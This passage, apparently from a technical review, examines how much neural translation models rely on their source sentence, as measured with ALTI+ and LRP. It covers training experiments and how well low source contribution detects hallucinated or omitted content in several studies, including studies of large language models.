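The evidence from Voita and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. The output they examined shows that the model produces common words and phrases in the first stage, but not why it relies less on the source at that point. A model with a useless encoder could hardly do better than to learn which words are common. Voita and colleagues also saw the same progression in a translation model with no separate encoder, where a single decoder reads the source and then continues with the translation. That model also had to learn from scratch how to represent the source, so it may have had the same reason to ignore the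 source early on, and the result doesn't necessarily count against the idea of a bypassed encoder.

### Forcing the model to use the source

If the model from scratch suffers because it ignores its encoder for too long, making it use the encoder from the start should help. Alastruey and colleagues tested this by changing the residual connection in the decoder's cross-attention. A standard decoder adds the cross-attention output, x_attn, to the residual vector, x_res. Theirs computes

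x_out = 0.65 · LN(x_attn) + 0.35 · LN(x_res),

where LN is layer normalization without its learned scale and shift. The normalization gives both vectors the same length before the weights apply. Without it, the model could escape the constraint by making the cross-attention output very short or the residual very long. The researchers chose 0.65 to match the source contribution at which the two better models had settled.

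The BLEU scores on three language pairs were:

| Speech model | English–German | English–Spanish | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 20.4 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| From scratch, reweighted residual | 22.2 | 27.2 | 32.4 |
| Pretrained encoder | 22.4 | 27.3 | 32.3 |

The change closed most of the gap for German and Spanish and all of it for French, without any pretraining. (The paper's text reports a gain of 1.3 points, but the German figures in its table show a gain of 1.8.) The change made no difference to the text model, which stayed at 31.6, or to the German speech model with a pretrained encoder, which stayed at 21.8 when the researchers scored its single best checkpoint. Their explanation predicts this, since neither model had trouble using its source.

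However, a weight of 0.65 does not give the source 65% of the contribution over the whole network, as the researchers intended, because it applies in every decoder layer and its effect compounds with depth. If each of six layers kept only 35% from the residual, the source would end up with about 99.8% of the prediction and the prefix with 0.2%. A 65% source contribution overall would need a weight nearer 0.16. These figures are rough, because ALTI's layer contributions also depend on the directions of the vectors, but the difference between 65% and 99.8% is too large for that to matter.

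The English–German ablations support the same conclusion. The model scored 21.8 with the weights but no normalization, and 21.6 with normalization and equal weights, so two thirds of the improvement came without the 0.65 weighting. Alastruey and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a source contribution of 50%, which is below the best level, but equal weights in six layers would also put the source far above 65%.

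The experiment therefore supports the general idea that pushing a speech model to rely on its source early in training helps, but gives much less support to 65% as a target. Even the evidence for the general idea is incomplete. The researchers report BLEU for the modified model but not its source contribution, so normalizing the two vectors may have made training easier for some other reason. They also used a learning rate designed for models with a pretrained encoder, and acknowledge that tuning it could improve the models trained from scratch. Measuring the modified model with ALTI+ during training would show whether its source contribution rises earlier, and at what level it settles.

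## Does a low source contribution reveal a hallucination?

The best-known use of ALTI+ is to flag translations with an unusually low source contribution as likely hallucinations. This requires only the translation model, with no reference translation or second model to judge the output. But it assumes that a model that relies heavily on the source also uses it correctly.

### Induced hallucinations

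Hallucinations are rare in ordinary text, so Ferrando and colleagues first provoked them by inserting the token for unknown words into the target prefix of their German–English model. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at least 20 without the extra token and at most 3 with it. In these cases the source contribution fell sharply.

Voita and colleagues had already found a similar effect with LRP. They gave their English–French model the beginnings of unrelated French sentences as prefixes and measured what its next prediction depended on. The source contribution was far lower than with genuine prefixes at every position, even after a single random token. The remaining source contribution came from many source tokens instead of a few relevant ones. Of the models they compared, the one that used minimum risk training kept the highest source contribution.

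Both experiments are weak evidence that source contribution can detect hallucinations, because they alter the prefix and then measure how much it contributes. In the random-prefix experiment, the researchers, not the model, wrote the unrelated text. The BLEU thresholds in the other experiment select only cases where the translation changed almost completely. Natural hallucinations occur without an altered prefix and may affect only part of the sentence.

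### Natural hallucinations

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to test the hypothesis on hallucinations that arose naturally. It used an existing set of 3,415 German–English translations, which ten methods for finding faulty output had picked from 1.8 million translations by one model. Professional annotators had labelled 323 of them as hallucinations, 1,044 as having less serious errors, and the rest as correct. Some of the hallucinations repeat words or phrases. The others are mostly fluent, and are either "fully detached", with no content that the source supports, or "strongly detached", with a large unsupported part.

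For each translation, the researchers averaged the source contribution over all tokens. The main baseline was Seq-Logprob, the model's own log-probability for the translation divided by its length, which had beaten earlier detectors on the same data. They also tested external models, including LaBSE, which compares the meanings of sentences in different languages, and COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference.

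The table gives two percentages for each detector. AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing scores 50%. Precision at 90% recall is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision | All hallucinations: AUC | All hallucinations: precision |
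|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 93.5 | 31.0 | 83.0 | 13.9 |
| ALTI+ | 98.7 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 12.5 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 6.0 | 70.2 | 14.2 |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 70.3 | 91.7 | 25.9 |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ had more than twice the precision of Seq-Logprob and nearly matched LaBSE. For all hallucinations together, its precision was poor. To catch nine tenths of them, it had to flag roughly 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, and only 12.5% of those flagged were hallucinations. Flagging at random would give a precision of about 9.5%, the share of hallucinations in the set.

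Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens is the reason. If, for example, the source contributed 65% to each normal token and 30% to each detached one, a fully detached translation would average 30%, which stands out. A translation with only five of its twenty tokens detached would average about 56%, much closer to a correct translation. The scores of the strongly detached hallucinations fit this explanation because they form two clusters, one near the fully detached cases and one near ordinary errors. Seq-Logprob is also an average, and its scores show the same two clusters.

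A similar problem arises outside translation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) studies models that answer from retrieved documents, and finds that averaging LRP scores over a whole response lets the many linking words outweigh the content words. Taking the maximum instead makes the scores noisy.

Dale and colleagues also used ALTI+ to replace bad translations. They generated alternatives by leaving on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, and chose the alternative with the highest source contribution. Three annotators judged the results for 200 source sentences. The hallucination rate fell from 53% for the original translations to 22% after reranking with either ALTI+ or COMET-QE, and to 16% with LaBSE. The share of correct translations rose from 20% to 49% with ALTI+, 54%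 with COMET-QE and 56% with LaBSE.

ALTI+ therefore removed as many hallucinations as a model trained to judge translations. However, the annotators didn't judge translations picked at random from the alternatives, so some of the improvement may come from translating a badly translated sentence again. ALTI+ was also poor at choosing between reasonable translations. When the original was already correct, reranking with ALTI+ slightly lowered the average score on COMET, a quality measure that uses a reference translation, from 0.27 to 0.25.

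### More languages

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to 18 translation directions, using the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model from Meta. Its dataset pairs English with five high-resource languages and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and Spanish with Yoruba. Professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions in 144 to 197 translations per direction, both for whole sentences and for individual words.

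ALTI+ did not keep its advantage. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked the worse of two translations as worse, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over all directions, Seq-Logprob scored 0.79 for hallucinations and ALTI+ scored 0.74. Seq-Logprob was also the most consistent of the earlier detectors across languages. BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model that predicts how similar a translation is in meaning to its source, matched the best detectors for high-resource languages and beat them for low-resource ones. Most of the other external models did badly on the low-resource languages because they had too little training data for them.

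Besides using different languages, this test differs from the German–English one by rewarding a detector for ranking partial hallucinations correctly, and these are the cases where averaging hurts detection most. One Spanish translation renders "Speaker of the House" with the added words "de Representantes" ("of Representatives"), which the annotators marked as a hallucination. The translation's source contribution was 64%, the same as that of a fully correct translation among the paper's examples. The addition is also a natural way to say this in Spanish, so failing to detect it is not a serious error.

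Scoring single words avoids the averaging problem, and at that level ALTI+ identified hallucinations better than log-probability did. Combining the two worked better still, partly because their errors differ. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model has many options, while ALTI+ tends to flag the ends of words, because the pieces already written largely determine the last one. The researchers gave each word the score of its most suspicious piece, so long words split into many pieces by the tokenizer may seem more likely to be hallucinated than they are.

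### Omissions

To detect omissions, Dale and colleagues used a transposed score, which measures how much the model used each source token over the whole translation and averages the results. A low value suggests that the model skipped part of the source. On translations without hallucinations, this score detected omissions best, at 0.77, compared with 0.56 for Seq-Logprob and 0.48 for the ordinary source contribution.

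Some of this success may come from length alone. If a source token's score is the sum of its shares in all the target tokens, then the transposed score is

transposed score = source contribution × (target tokens / source tokens).

The paper's examples are consistent with this formula. When "Kemet." stays "Kemet." in Spanish, the source contribution and the transposed score are both 0.69. When the translation drops the second of two English sentences, they are 0.56 and 0.29. A translation that leaves something out is usually short, so a detector that only compared lengths might also do well. Testing one would show how much the token contributions add. They are more clearly useful for single words, where the transposed method was better than log-probability at identifying which source words were missing.

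### Translation out of English

Ferrando and colleagues found low source contributions for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa. They suggested that text in a low-resource language might act on the model like a corrupted prefix and push it towards hallucinating. In HalOmi, the low-resource pairs do have more hallucinations when the model translates from English than when it translates into English.

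Noisier sources could explain part of the difference, though. The low-resource sets for translation from English include comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as well as clean text, while those for translation into English contain only clean text. High-resource pairs show the opposite pattern, with more hallucinations in translations into English.

The detection scores give the idea some further support. ALTI+ scored higher than Seq-Logprob at detecting hallucinations and omissions together in translations from English into all three low-resource languages, for example 0.69 against 0.58 for Yoruba. It scored lower in all three reverse directions. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were fewer than 200 translations per direction, but we would expect it if hallucinations in these languages come from relying too much on the prefix.

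### Hallucinations that draw on the source

Dale and colleagues also measured how much artificial hallucinations distort a comparison of detectors. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention block in NLLB by 0.3, which produced more faulty translations. Annotators labelled these in the same way as before. On this set ALTI+ rose from 0.74 to 0.83 and Seq-Logprob fell from 0.79 to 0.72, reversing their ranking. The test is biased towards ALTI+ because weakening cross-attention directly reduces the source contribution that ALTI+ measures.

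In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) corrupted the source sentence instead. They misspelled or capitalized words, or inserted a random token at the start, and kept the cases where an English–Chinese model then produced an almost completely different translation. This gave 2,200 pairs of normal and hallucinated output. They measured contributions with the same version of LRP as Voita and colleagues.

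The hallucinations had slightly higher source contributions than the normal translations, by about 0.1 on a scale from zero to one. They stood out because the model relied on the same few source tokens throughout, especially ones near the beginning, whereas in a normal translation the important tokens change as the model works through the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the distribution of source contributions in neighbouring stretches of the translation. High similarity means that the distribution stayed static.

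They then trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on artificial cases and tested it on natural ones. Its AUC was 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. Without the features that measure how static the distribution is, the AUCs fell to 76.6 and 80.0. About 45% of the German–English test translations and 27% of the English–Chinese ones were hallucinations, far more than in normal use. In a more realistic trial on 10,000 news sentences, nine of the twenty translations that the classifier ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations.

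The most likely reason the source contribution rose here, when it had fallen in the other experiments, is that the hallucinations arose differently. A corrupted prefix or weakened cross-attention leaves the model with less usable information from the source. A corrupted source sentence still reaches the decoder, and one odd token may make the whole translation wrong, in which case the source contribution would be high because the source caused the error. The models also differ, and nobody has ruled that out as a cause. The choice of LRP cannot be the whole reason, because LRP also showed a large fall when Voita and colleagues used random prefixes.

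Natural hallucinations could be of either kind. The fully detached ones in the German–English set mostly had low source contributions. Xu and colleagues' natural cases don't show which kind they are, because their classifier used only how contributions were distributed within the source, not the source's total share. They released their data and models, so other researchers could calculate the total with ALTI+. ALTI+ also gives each source token's share at each step, which is enough to check whether the distribution stays static.

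### Large language models

All of these tests used encoder-decoder models from 2023 or earlier. Large language models now do much translation work and make different errors. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes outputs found at a commercial translation provider. Some add an explanation or refuse to translate offensive text. Others are fluent and correct except for a few plausible words. For example, one Dutch translation of a sentence about a "nuclear and ballistic missile program" added that the programme was North Korea's.

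An average source contribution would probably miss such a small addition, for the same reason it misses partial hallucinations. LaBSE was inadequate for these cases too. A refusal is a different problem, because it may depend heavily on the offensive words in the source without translating any of them.

Vasileva and Sim cite ALTI+ as an inspiration but look for runs of two or three translated words that a separate alignment model cannot match to the source. They do this because they lack access to the translation model's attention when they evaluate its output, and ALTI+ would need even more of the model's internal values. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) also relies on a separate model, BLASER 2.0-QE, to find hallucinations for training data.

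*Fact over Fiction* (2026) presents a trained detector for Sinhala–English translation that reached an AUC of 97.2 on synthetic errors, compared with 88.0 for log-probability and 88.2 for LaBSE. A version given only the English output still reached 85.0, so the synthetic errors were partly recognizable without the source, and natural hallucinations may be harder to detect.

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, tested source contribution in large language models. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, a general model from Meta, and Tower, which is Llama-2 trained further on multilingual and translated text. These models have no encoder, so the original ALTI applies to them directly. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by the sentence to translate. They totaled the contributions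 of each example, the source sentence and the target prefix separately.

In Tower, the source sentence usually contributed the most throughout the translation. Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. The prefix's share grew as the translation got longer, and the source's share fell near the end, much as Voita and colleagues had found in an encoder-decoder model.

In one German–English case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the source sentence. The source's average share was about a quarter of that example's. As Tower copied, the example's share rose steeply and the source's fell. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly, with the usual pattern of shares. But a low source share at the start did not always lead to an error. In some correct translations, the models relied first on a similar example and then on the source, so the change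 in shares over time was more informative than the shares at the first few tokens.

Low source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3 for Tower from German to English and 88.7 for Tower from English to Russian. For Llama-2 from English to Russian, the AUC was 52.3, which is close to chance. These figures rest on only 11, 10 and 23 hallucinations respectively, which another language model labelled. Zaranis and colleagues found that Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example in the prompt, while Llama-2's were not. The higher AUCs for Tower may therefore show that ALTI is good at detecting copying, and be little evidence that it detects other hallucinations.

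A low source share is also harder to interpret when the prompt contains other useful text. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) studied language models that translate idioms with the help of retrieved explanations, and found that attention moved from the idiom to the explanation whether the explanation was right or wrong. Attention weights are a poor measure of contributions, but if ALTI showed the same shift, a low source share could accompany a good translation of an idiom as easily as a bad one.
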